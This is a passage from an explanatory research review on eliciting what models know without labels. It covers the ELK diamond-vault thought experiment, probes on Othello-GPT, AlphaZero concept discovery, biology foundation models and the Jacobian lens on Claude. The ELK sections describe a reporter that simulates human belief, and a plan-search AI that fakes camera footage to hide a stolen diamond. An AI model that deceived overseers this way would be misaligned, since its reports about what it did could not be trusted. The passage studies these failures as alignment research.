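| Burns and colleagues, GPT-4 with a weak supervisor | None of the four; a weak model's mistakes | About half of the gap recovered, nearly 80% with the confidence term | Human errors that the model can predict well |
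| Burns and colleagues, images | Resembles an unanswered question for the model, though people know the answer | 42% and 58% of the gap recovered | Answers that people don't know |
| Yao and colleagues | None of the four; a weak model's mistakes | Students outperform supervisors only after enough pretraining | Whether concepts or remembered answers make the difference |
| Jang and colleagues | None of the four; the answers are known | AUROC restored from 0.650 to 0.802 under a negated question | Removing human belief instead of instructions |

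## When the model's concepts do not match human concepts

Label-free methods start from a sentence that people can write, such as "The diamond is still in the vault." A model could predict the world very well without any variable for diamonds or vaults. Whether such a model has a truth direction for the sentence depends on how its variables relate to the human ones.

### Two models of the same vault

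Christiano and colleagues set their diamond example in a building run by an AI. A predictor takes the camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera will show next. A search tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. Because some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, people can judge them only by the video, so the search may pick one that replaces the diamond with a fake.

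To find out what the predictor knows, the researchers add a reporter, a second output trained to answer questions using the predictor's internal computations. They assume for simplicity that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a separate variable for each point in space, recording what is there.

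A direct translator computes the human variable from the predictor's variables. It searches the points in space for the diamond, then checks which of the human's options covers that point. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

During training, a weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering is obvious on screen. The diamond is always where a person watching the video would infer it is, so the two reporters agree on every training question. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and people can't label those cases correctly.

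Christiano and colleagues look for ways to label more cases. Someone who tampers with the camera knows what happened even if onlookers don't. But a reporter can learn to imitate the best-informed human, and it will still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows. People could adopt the predictor's own model of the world, which covers the attack. In the worst case, though, that model has no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so it doesn't help them answer their original question. Working out how the model's variables correspond to human ones is called ontology identification. In 2021 the researchers couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

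### What the report assumes

The report covers only what it calls narrow elicitation, where the question already means something to people and the answer is clear to anyone who understands what is happening. The researchers leave out borderline cases and don't require the AI to explain new concepts. They also accept that important things may happen that people have no way to ask about. They accept these limits because an AI that keeps people safe gives them time to settle harder questions later. If it ever becomes unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

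They also assume that functions from the predictor's variables to the human ones exist. They admit in a footnote that they can't precisely specify these functions and have no general reason to expect them to exist. The intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality, so one can translate from the predictor's variables to reality and from there to the human variables. This seems safe for diamonds, but less safe for a human concept that doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

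Concept mismatch therefore comes in three degrees.

| Mismatch | How the human statement relates to the model's variables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A short calculation gives its truth value | The diamond's location, from a list of what is at each point |
| Complicated | A calculation exists but is long or tangled | How many people are in a room, from the states of physical fields |
| Crosscutting | The statement has no definite value in the model's terms, or the model's fact has no human sentence | Whether "miasma" (bad air) caused an illness that the model attributes to a virus |

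Under a simple mismatch, even a linear probe may be enough. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the diamond is at point $i$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{diamond in vault} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{vault}} u_i$$

This is a weighted sum, with weight 1 for points inside the vault and 0 for points outside. A probe can read the answer even though the predictor has no concept of a vault.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong question

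The best-studied example of a slightly harder mismatch comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no picture or description of the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

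The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer reduced the error to 1.7%. These results suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same model and changed the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. These are the best accuracies they report for any layer:

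| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies for the new labels and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer version of the model.

The 75% accuracy overstates how well linear probes read colour. In Li and colleagues' data, about 53% of squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed each disc's colour at random would score about $0.53 + 0.47/2 = 76.5\%$. So the linear probes were probably detecting which squares were empty and learning very little about colour.

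To see why, let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", let $s$ be $+1$ on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's, and let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one. Then

$$c = m\,s$$

This is an exclusive-or, because a disc is white when either it belongs to the opponent or it is White's turn, but not both. No weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ can compute it, as in the earlier example of a statement that is true exactly when two features match.

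A linear probe could still read colour if the network multiplied $m$ by $s$ and stored the result. Othello-GPT apparently doesn't, since the linear colour probe's accuracy stays near 75% in every later layer. The product isn't needed to predict legal moves, which depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

Nanda and colleagues also checked that the model uses the directions they found. They pushed its activations along the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square, then compared its moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push and 0.12 with a more elaborate method based on the nonlinear probe.

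So a linear probe may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. This mismatch is about as mild as one could be, since knowing whose turn it is removes it completely, yet it was enough to make linear probes for colour fail. It could also mislead someone who tested a probe only on Black's turns. "Mine" and "black" are the same thing there, so a probe for "mine" would look like an excellent probe for "black", even though it would get the colour of nearly every disc wrong on White's turns.

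Nanda and colleagues could find the better labels because they understood the game and could check against the true board positions. For a model with superhuman knowledge, people may not know which relabelling to try.

### From a readable fact to a truth direction

Even the 99.6% probe isn't a truth direction, because Othello-GPT doesn't take sentences as input. Suppose a language model represents a fact $f$ along a clean direction, with $f = +1$ if a disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Both texts in a contrast pair contain the question of whether the disc is black, but one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". Let $a$ be $+1$ for "Yes" and $-1$ for "No". A text is true when $a$ and $f$ match, so its truth value is $af$, which is another exclusive-or.

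If the model never combines the two, label-free methods can't use the direction for $f$. The disc is the same colour in both texts of the pair, so $f$ cancels when PCA subtracts their activations. A CCS probe along this direction gives both texts the same probability, which the consistency term penalises. If the probe's weighted sum is $f$, the average loss is about 0.52, roughly twice that of a probe that always outputs 0.5. A probe trained on labelled board positions could easily read $f$.

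So a truth direction requires the model to compare the sentence with the fact. If it does, the mismatch between its concepts and ours may not matter. The model might use a long calculation to translate its own variables into "the disc is black", then store the result along one direction, where a linear probe can read it. Training is more likely to produce this translation for subjects people write about accurately than for facts nobody has written about. Othello commentators say "black" and "white", for example, so a model that predicts their commentary should need to compute colour. The answer to Christiano's question to Burns about how simply truth can be decoded depends largely on whether the model has already done this translation.

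A model whose concepts differ from human concepts in a complicated way may still have a truth direction, but it may also have no fixed place where the answer is stored. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a hypothetical predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A claim's position on the list could depend on which other facts the predictor inferred first. The claim that the diamond is gone might be tenth in one case and four-hundredth in another. No single direction would then carry the answer, even though the predictor had computed it.

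The model may also never compute the human fact at all. Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must know about the tampering if it correctly predicts the doctored video. Othello-GPT may complicate this argument, because from about the middle of the game it sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may be enough late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The model still uses its board representation in these positions, since changing the representation changes the moves. But a correct prediction doesn't quite prove that the model first worked out every fact a person would use to explain it.

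### Making the training answers come out true

A researcher who can't read a fact with a linear probe might try a more powerful reporter. But Christiano and colleagues warn that when human concepts are very complicated functions of a model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure people are looking for.

One critic of their report explained this in terms of logic, treating a reporter as a dictionary that matches human words to parts of the network, then reads off whether a sentence is true. Training only requires the answers that people gave to come out true, and many dictionaries can achieve this. One might match "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs, if that happened to fit all the training answers. The reporter would be honest in the sense that it passes on exactly what its dictionary gives, but the answers wouldn't be about diamonds.

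Accidental matches like this are a risk when there are few examples. Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions, so a linear probe can generally fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 513 examples. Nanda and colleagues trained their probes on far more data than that and tested them on 1,000 new games, so an accidental match can't explain their result.

Other wrong dictionaries fit any amount of data. If we rotate an Othello board by half a turn, the starting position and the rules stay the same. A dictionary that gives each square the name of the opposite square therefore keeps every true general statement about the game true, such as "every move flips at least one disc". Only a statement about a particular square would expose the swap. The critic gives a similar example from physics, in which a model of the solar system without its labels could pass for a model of an atom.

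The hardest version to rule out is a reporter that works out what a person would answer, then finds an interpretation of the network that makes this answer true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know procedures for constructing one. The critic worries that training could find a similar procedure that builds an interpretation from the network's parts. This reporter would agree with people on new questions as well as old ones, including the question about the doctored footage. It is in effect a human simulator, even though every answer is "true" of the network under some interpretation.

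The Alignment Research Center describes a related trick. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then answers every question about that world. Its answers are consistent with each other and change when the predictor's state changes, as a direct translator's would, but the details are invented.

The obvious defence is to use one simple translation between the model's concepts and human ones for all questions. CCS with a linear probe does roughly this, because it uses a single direction and can't interpret each sentence differently. It also isn't trained to match human answers. The reinterpretation argument therefore adds little to Farquhar and colleagues' earlier proof that a consistent set of CCS answers needn't be the true one. The argument matters much more for flexible reporters, which researchers may have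 to use if the mismatch between concepts is complicated.

Preferring the simplest reporter that fits the data helps only while the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, but its size doesn't depend on the predictor's. A direct translator may grow with every level between the predictor's concepts and ours, from rigid bodies down to molecules, atoms and fields. Christiano and colleagues expect the translator to eventually become the more complicated of the two, at least in the worst case. Language models could make this problem worse, because if a model has already computed what people believe, a probe can simulate a human by reading a single direction in its activations.

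The critic would instead train the reporter on the work of people who study how networks work internally, so that the network's structure constrains it. These experts would trace each concept from when it first appears in training, much as the name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. This would exclude many arbitrary dictionaries, but the reporter would also learn any misreadings that the experts share.

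### When there is nothing to translate into

When the mismatch is crosscutting, alien concepts do imply that the model has no truth direction, but only for the affected statements. A model that thinks in terms of viruses can still have a good truth direction for statements about diamonds.

When human concepts don't match the model's, some questions can still have correct answers while others may not. Suppose people explain flu by miasma and ten guests fall ill with it after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to answer that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people use the word for. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the answer should be no. In cases between these two, there may be no correct answer.

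CCS handles the cases in between badly. If the model's best translation of "miasma was present" into its own concepts has a probability of 50%, the loss is lower for a feature that tracks human belief and gives a confident "Yes". With an ordinary shared mistake, the human-belief feature and the feature that tracks the model's knowledge can have equal loss. CCS's answer about miasma may fairly describe how people use the word, but we would learn nothing from it about what the model knows about viruses.

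Label-free methods can't elicit a fact that no human sentence expresses, because there is nothing to put in the contrast pair. Christiano and colleagues mostly accept this limitation. They imagine tiny machines in Bob's brain that influence him to say "7" when someone asks for a random number. They don't mind if the AI calls the choice random, since people have no better explanation of such choices. But if a machine makes Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, the AI must not claim that he learned it at school, because people have a definite explanation for that kind of answer, and here it is false.

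That seems a sensible place to draw the line, but people can't always tell which side their question is on. The same critic imagines someone in 1763 guarding a lump of jade, a century before the discovery that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and the AI's plan would turn it into nephrite. The question "Is the jade still in the vault?" sounds clear to the owner, and "Yes" is correct in the English of 1763. But if jadeite is what the owner would value on learning the difference, they would not find out from that answer that they had lost it.

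A reporter could try to catch this by answering the question under several more precise versions of the human concept. The answer is yes if "jade" means either mineral or only nephrite, but no if it means only jadeite. Because the answers differ, the reporter would say "Yes" and add a warning that this leaves out something the owner doesn't yet understand. The critic doubts that such warnings would be much use, because a very capable model might attach them to nearly everything. Letting the reporter adopt the more precise meaning on its own would also be risky, because it would use familiar words with new meanings.

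It may also be hard to decide which precise versions of a concept count. In another discussion of the problem, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ works, but the dog can't live on any food on Earth. An owner who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog is healthy. Nobody would mind if the robot did the same to a diamond. The difference comes from what people want from dogs and diamonds, which can't be worked out from the physics alone.

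One reply was that the reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could stick to plans whose results are clear in human terms. Nobody would then have to settle every odd case, although the reporter would still need to recognise the mirrored dog as one of them. People can also learn the missing concept, and researchers have tried to teach them chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero. Once people have a word for the concept, they can write the contrast pair.

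## Evidence from models that learned things people did not know

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned from only the rules and games against itself, and came to play better than any person. Because it never saw a human game, it has no feature representing human beliefs that a method could pick up instead of the truth. This makes it a simpler case than a language model for testing whether people can find and understand something that only a machine knows.

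### Concepts from better and worse lines of play

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that researchers can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. That kind of test starts from a known concept, so it can't find one that people lack. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such concepts without using human labels. They published a later version in PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

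They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that each concept is a direction in the activations, and accept that they may miss concepts the network represents nonlinearly.

To decide where to look, they counted how many independent directions the activations span in AlphaZero's own games and in grandmasters' games, using 17,184 positions. In two late layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more directions than those from grandmasters' games, although the raw positions from AlphaZero's games spanned fewer. This suggests that those layers hold something absent from human play, but it's a crude sign because a few odd positions can also add directions.

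To choose a move, AlphaZero combines its network with a tree search, which tries out many continuations and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Schut and colleagues take the line that the search prefers and a worse line from the same position. If an idea explains the preference, the direction for that idea should read higher along the better line. With $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines, they look for the vector $v$ that solves

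$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t \le T$$

The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the vector's entries, so minimising it favours a vector with few non-zero entries. (As written, a vector of zeros meets every condition, so in practice the better line has to win by some margin.)

Suppose the activations have only two entries, and subtracting the worse line's activations from the better line's gives (2, −0.5) after the first move and (1, 0.5) after the second. If the required margin is 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.67, 0.67) both qualify. The search selects (1, 0) because its entries sum to 1, while those of the other vector sum to 1.34.

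For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They skip pairs of lines that score about equally in the search, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add worse lines that branch off later in the sequence, which leaves fewer vectors that fit.

A short LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, relates these pairs to the contrast pairs of Burns and colleagues. The two methods look alike, but CCS has no indication of which half of a pair is true, whereas AlphaZero's search has already graded the two lines. Those grades ultimately come from games that AlphaZero won, drew or lost. The chess method therefore needs no human labels mainly because the rules of chess provide a substitute. A language model has no similar substitute when it reads a question such as "Will this new drug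 beat a placebo?"

### What the filters removed

The researchers next tested whether each concept could be taught. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector meets the same kind of conditions. They used these to train a student network, an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned the concept, and kept a concept only if its prototypes helped the student play similar positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

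A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in human games and then from those in AlphaZero's games, and kept the vector if AlphaZero's games gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

Some of the rejected vectors were probably never concepts. Each vector has to satisfy conditions from only a small set of lines, in a space with many dimensions, so some will fit by accident. The 97.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's chess that people could never learn.

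Other rejected vectors may be real concepts that this student was too weak to learn. A beginner learns little from examples of a plan that depends on ideas they haven't learned, and Schut and colleagues link the 97.6% to their choice of student. The method also looks for one concept per plan, so a plan that combines two ideas could produce a vector that teaches neither. Rejected vectors look much the same in all these cases, so the filter can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is hard to translate, which matters to anyone worried about concept mismatch.

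Passing the filter doesn't guarantee that people can learn a concept either. The student is a less trained version of AlphaZero that represents positions in the same way, so it may learn concepts that a person would find baffling. A grandmaster might also learn some concepts that the student couldn't. The novelty filter compares games, so it would count an idea as new if grandmasters know it but rarely play it.

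### How the grandmasters did

Four of the world's top grandmasters, world champions among them, took part in the final test. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles built from the surviving concepts. They then studied similar positions together with AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their score was the share of puzzles on which they agreed with AlphaZero. The 2023 preprint gives these results:

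| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | +42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | +25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | +17 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | +6 |

All four players improved, but they were tested on few puzzles. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player's gain would be a single puzzle. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would rise together one time in 16. Practice at this unusual kind of puzzle may also have helped a little. The results are decent evidence that strong players can learn at least some of these concepts, but weak evidence of how well they learn them.

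In one of the prototypes, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened black king. Most players would attack by capturing with a rook on h5. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This takes the pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but by AlphaZero's analysis it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

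Schut and colleagues roughly describe this concept as dynamic manoeuvring across the whole board, though they find it difficult to label without oversimplifying. The grandmasters' comments showed they understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans, which often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. The researchers conjecture that people acquire habits about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own. If that's right, the mismatch was fairly mild, because the grandmasters already knew most of the ideas involved.

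The players learned the concept from examples and had no word for it afterward. They still couldn't write a contrast pair about the concept itself, but they could have written one about its consequences before they studied it. For example, any chess player can understand the question "Does moving the queen to c1 keep White's advantage?", and AlphaZero's evaluation of the position gives the answer.

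The rook capture is also about as close to a shared mistake as a documented example can get, since strong players would have agreed on it and been wrong. AlphaZero avoided it because it learned from the results of games, not from what people think about attacking a weak king. A language model doesn't have that protection because it learns from what people write.

### Features in models of cells and genomes

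In biology, no set of rules determines the answers, and far more is unknown. Single-cell foundation models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examines two of them, Geneformer and scGPT. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to express a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

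Kendiukhov's atlases cover over 107,000 features across 30 layers of the two models. Between 29% and 59% of the features match entries in databases of known biology, such as lists of genes involved in the same process. So a good deal of what these models learned takes a form that biologists recognise.

The features that match nothing in the databases are the natural place to look for new knowledge. But a missing match is weak evidence of a discovery, because the feature might just as well be noise or a blend of several known processes. To establish a discovery, a researcher would have to predict a result that isn't in the databases and confirm it in new data.

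Kendiukhov also found that singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, missed 99.8% of the features. PCA on contrast pairs works on differences between activations instead, but a label-free method that looks only for the directions of greatest variance can still miss nearly everything a model represents.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) compared features of the same models with experimental data. The method switches off a feature and records how later features respond. Kendiukhov then checked the implied effects against CRISPRi experiments, in which biologists turn down one gene in living cells and measure what happens to the others. The implied direction of the effect was correct 56.4% of the time, where chance would be 50% if rises and falls were equally common.

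Kendiukhov concludes that the features capture which genes tend to be active together, but not which gene controls which. The atlases support this conclusion. In a control that drew on several tissues, only 5 of 48 transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on and off) gave results that reflected regulation, a marginal improvement on the main test.

Both models contain the same 1,142 pairs of linked biological domains, over ten times as many as chance would produce, so those links are unlikely to be accidents of one network. But both models learned from the same kind of measurements, so the shared links could still reflect genes that merely rise and fall together rather than genes that control each other.

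Finding features in these models was the easy part of label-free elicitation. Suppose a biologist asks a good unanswered question, such as whether turning down gene A would lower gene B. The models contain a clean feature that looks relevant, but it would be a poor guide to the answer if a third gene drives both.

Tools for interpreting DNA models are also at an early stage. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for such models, includes a sparse autoencoder that its developers call an initial step and not a fully validated tool for biological discovery. The library interprets a feature by relating it to quantities that researchers supply, such as sequence length or the presence of a certain motif. A feature that represents something nobody has thought to measure would fit none of these quantities well, and a user might set it aside as uninterpretable.

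### Accurate predictions with no general law behind them

Researchers found features of some kind in both chess and biology. A model might also predict well without having a general concept to find. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit decades before Newton explained the orbit with a force. A network trained on planets' positions might likewise learn regularities good enough for prediction without learning the concept of gravity.

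*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) introduces the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a trained model has absorbed a proposed theory of the world. A model's inductive bias is the kind of function it tends to learn when the data leave several options open. The researchers build many small synthetic datasets that obey the theory, fit the trained model to each one, and look at how it extrapolates to new inputs. If the model has absorbed the theory, its predictions should match the theory's distinctions. For example, it should give the same answer for two sequences of observations that leave the planets in the same state.

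Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted trajectories very accurately, but it failed to apply Newtonian mechanics when they adapted it to related tasks. When they fine-tuned it to predict forces and looked for a formula that described its output, they got a different nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. They conclude that such models behave as if they had learned task-specific heuristics that don't carry over to other tasks. They report something similar for Othello, where a model can reconstruct just enough of the board to get the legal moves right.

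This bears on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that some function maps a good predictor's variables to the human ones. Such a function may exist for the planet's position, but to report the force on the planet, a reporter might have to work out physics that the predictor never did. A probe trained on labels would then be learning physics from its training data, and a label-free probe would have nothing to find.

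The result is limited because fine-tuning shows what a model readily uses, which may be less than it contains. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe recovered nearly the whole board. The orbit model could also have a general concept that isn't Newton's, such as the shape of an ellipse, and would then fail a test for forces. The changing formulas count against a single alternative law of force, but they don't rule out every other way of organising the same facts. People already know the right law in this case, so the experiment tests whether good predictions imply a general concept, not whether a model can know more physics than people do.

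### How much a language model can put into words

Unlike all these systems, language models have words for many of their concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) measures how much of what happens inside Anthropic's Claude models is in a form the models can readily put into words. Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They use a technique called the Jacobian lens. Take an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ in layer $\ell$ at one position in a text. A small change to it affects the final activations at that position and at later ones, and those determine which words the model outputs. The researchers compute this effect and average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

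$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output step gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to output "spider", immediately or later. The averaging removes effects specific to a single passage and leaves the general tendency.

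To measure how much of an activation these directions explain, the researchers approximate it as a sum of a small number of them with positive weights. They stop counting directions as active when adding another improves the approximation no more than adding a random direction would. By this measure, about 25 directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. Together they explain a modest share of the activations' variance, never more than 10% beyond what random directions explain.

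The figure is similar for individual concepts. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. In the median case, only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the verbalizable part. Since variance is proportional to the square of length, that part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

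This part is small, but it controls what the model reports. In one experiment, the model picked an item from a category, such as a sport, and the researchers swapped in a different item before it answered. Swapping only the verbalizable part of the two concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else.

Variance measures how much the activations move, not how much information they carry about the world, and many of the features outside the verbalizable part deal with syntax and bookkeeping. The variance figure therefore doesn't imply that over 90% of what the model knows is hidden.

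A model can have knowledge that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. The model had been using the same information all along but put it into verbal form only when asked about it.

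This is encouraging for unanswered questions, because a contrast pair presents the model with a question in much the same way and may bring up knowledge that the model otherwise uses silently. But line length and the other things the researchers tested all have ordinary names. A model might have no comparable way to bring up something like AlphaZero's plan with the queen, which even grandmasters struggled to name.

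The lens wouldn't reveal such a plan in any case. It uses no human labels, but it uses the model's vocabulary, so it finds only concepts that correspond to words people already have. The basic version handles only single tokens, and longer names require an extension of the method. The model may therefore have a concept even when the readout is empty.

A label-free probe doesn't have this limitation because it can use any direction in the activations, so it may well pick up information that the lens misses. In the most severe version of their test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active verbalizable directions at each position. The model almost completely lost the ability to answer two-step questions, but its scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Sentiment classification is also one of the tasks on which Burns and colleagues tested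 CCS, so good results on it needn't depend on the part of the model that produces its verbal reports.

### Useful features and true statements

None of these methods was designed to find out whether a statement is true, and a feature can be very useful without showing that. Suppose a chess position is a draw with perfect play, but when AlphaZero plays both sides, White wins 70% of the games in which it launches a certain attack, because the right defence is hard to find. A feature that favours the attack helps White win, even though the statement "White can force a win here" is false.

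The grandmasters' scores have the same limitation, since they measure agreement with AlphaZero. That's a reasonable measure because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but a player who learned one of its rare errors would also have scored a point. In chess, a sceptic can at least check a move by playing the position out or using another strong program.

The table compares what each model learned to do with a statement that someone might want to check.

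| Model | What its training rewards | What researchers found | A statement this doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Winning games against itself | Concepts that favour one plan over another | "White can force a win here" |
| Geneformer and scGPT | Predicting gene activity | Features for genes that are active together | "Turning down gene A lowers gene B" |
| The orbit model | Predicting planets' positions | No consistent law of force | "The force falls with the square of the distance" |
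| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Predicting text, then acting as an assistant | Directions for words that it is ready to say | "This passage is in Spanish" |

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues helps explain the last row, which may look odd because Claude can tell when a passage is in Spanish. When they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

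So the direction for "Spanish" determines what the model outputs about the passage, while something else represents the passage's actual language. The two normally agree and differed only during the swap. A probe trained on contrast pairs about a passage's language could be detecting either one. Running CCS on the model during the swap would show which.

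## Which case is more common where models outperform people

Questions that no one has answered probably far outnumber questions that people commonly get wrong, but the rarer case could still matter more. If a wrong answer does much more harm when people share a mistake, a few such questions could account for most of the damage.

Suppose people ask a model 1,000 questions that they can't answer correctly themselves. They have no view on 950 and share a mistaken belief about the other 50. Suppose also that a label-free method gets 30% of the 950 wrong (285 errors) and 90% of the 50 wrong (45 errors), because on those 50 it usually picks up the human-belief feature. With these invented numbers, errors on the 50 do more total harm only if each is more than about 6.3 times as harmful as an error on the 950.

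That ratio seems plausible for some uses. People who know that they don't know whether a drug works will test it before selling it, so a wrong answer leads only to a failed trial. People who are sure that the diamond is safe have no reason to check, and a wrong answer that agrees with them gives them none. They might have gone ahead anyway, whereas a wrong answer to an unanswered question can lead people to try something they would otherwise have left alone. It still seems fair to count the harm that label-free elicitation fails to prevent, since people want it partly as a safeguard and may drop other checks because they have it.

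### Why unanswered questions are so numerous

Most technical questions that humans can't answer correctly have no popular answer. In biology, for example, the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that databases of DNA from the ocean, soil and other habitats contain billions of gene sequences, and that scientists know the function of only a fraction of the genes. For nearly all the others, there is no human opinion for a model to imitate.

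The number of questions in each case depends on who writes them. Anyone can produce a billion unanswered questions by asking whether each of a billion distant digits of π is even. It makes more sense to count only questions whose answers matter enough that people would ask a model. Unanswered questions are probably still more common by this count, but by a smaller margin, because people tend to ask about things they have already thought about, and thinking about a question often leaves them with an expectation about the answer.

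### Why shared mistakes may turn up more often than expected

People also form confident views from misleading evidence, as with the tampered camera. An AI that picks plans by how good they look makes this more common. Suppose that out of every 10,000 possible plans, ten keep the diamond safe, one fakes the picture, and the rest visibly fail. People judging randomly chosen plans would be fooled by one in 10,000, but if the AI proposes only plans that look safe, they are fooled by one in eleven.

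Some uses of label-free elicitation deal almost entirely with mistakes that people share. Canavan and colleagues mention detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. People who notice nothing normally assume that nothing is wrong, so they are confidently mistaken in nearly every case that such a detector should catch.

Specialists can share a false belief without anyone having tampered with anything. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. He found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than $n$, and conjectured that for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ the maximum is below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ once $n$ is large enough. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ such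 pairs for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and arbitrarily large $n$.

In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and simplified the proof, and wrote that "perhaps most experts believed the conjecture". One of them, W. T. Gowers, had thought a little about the problem and never considered trying to disprove it. He thought the conjecture was probably true because it implied another one about distances, which mathematicians had since proved. His belief had therefore passed a kind of consistency check. No one could have seen the error by drawing points either, because the exponent in Alon and colleagues' explicit version exceeds 1 by only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$.

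This is probably about as close to a shared mistake as mathematics gets, but mathematicians didn't treat the statement as settled. They called it a conjecture, and Erdős offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. Still, if specialists would have given it a 90% chance of being true, a feature representing their belief would look confident enough to pass the "I don't know" test.

### Sorting the mathematics of 2026

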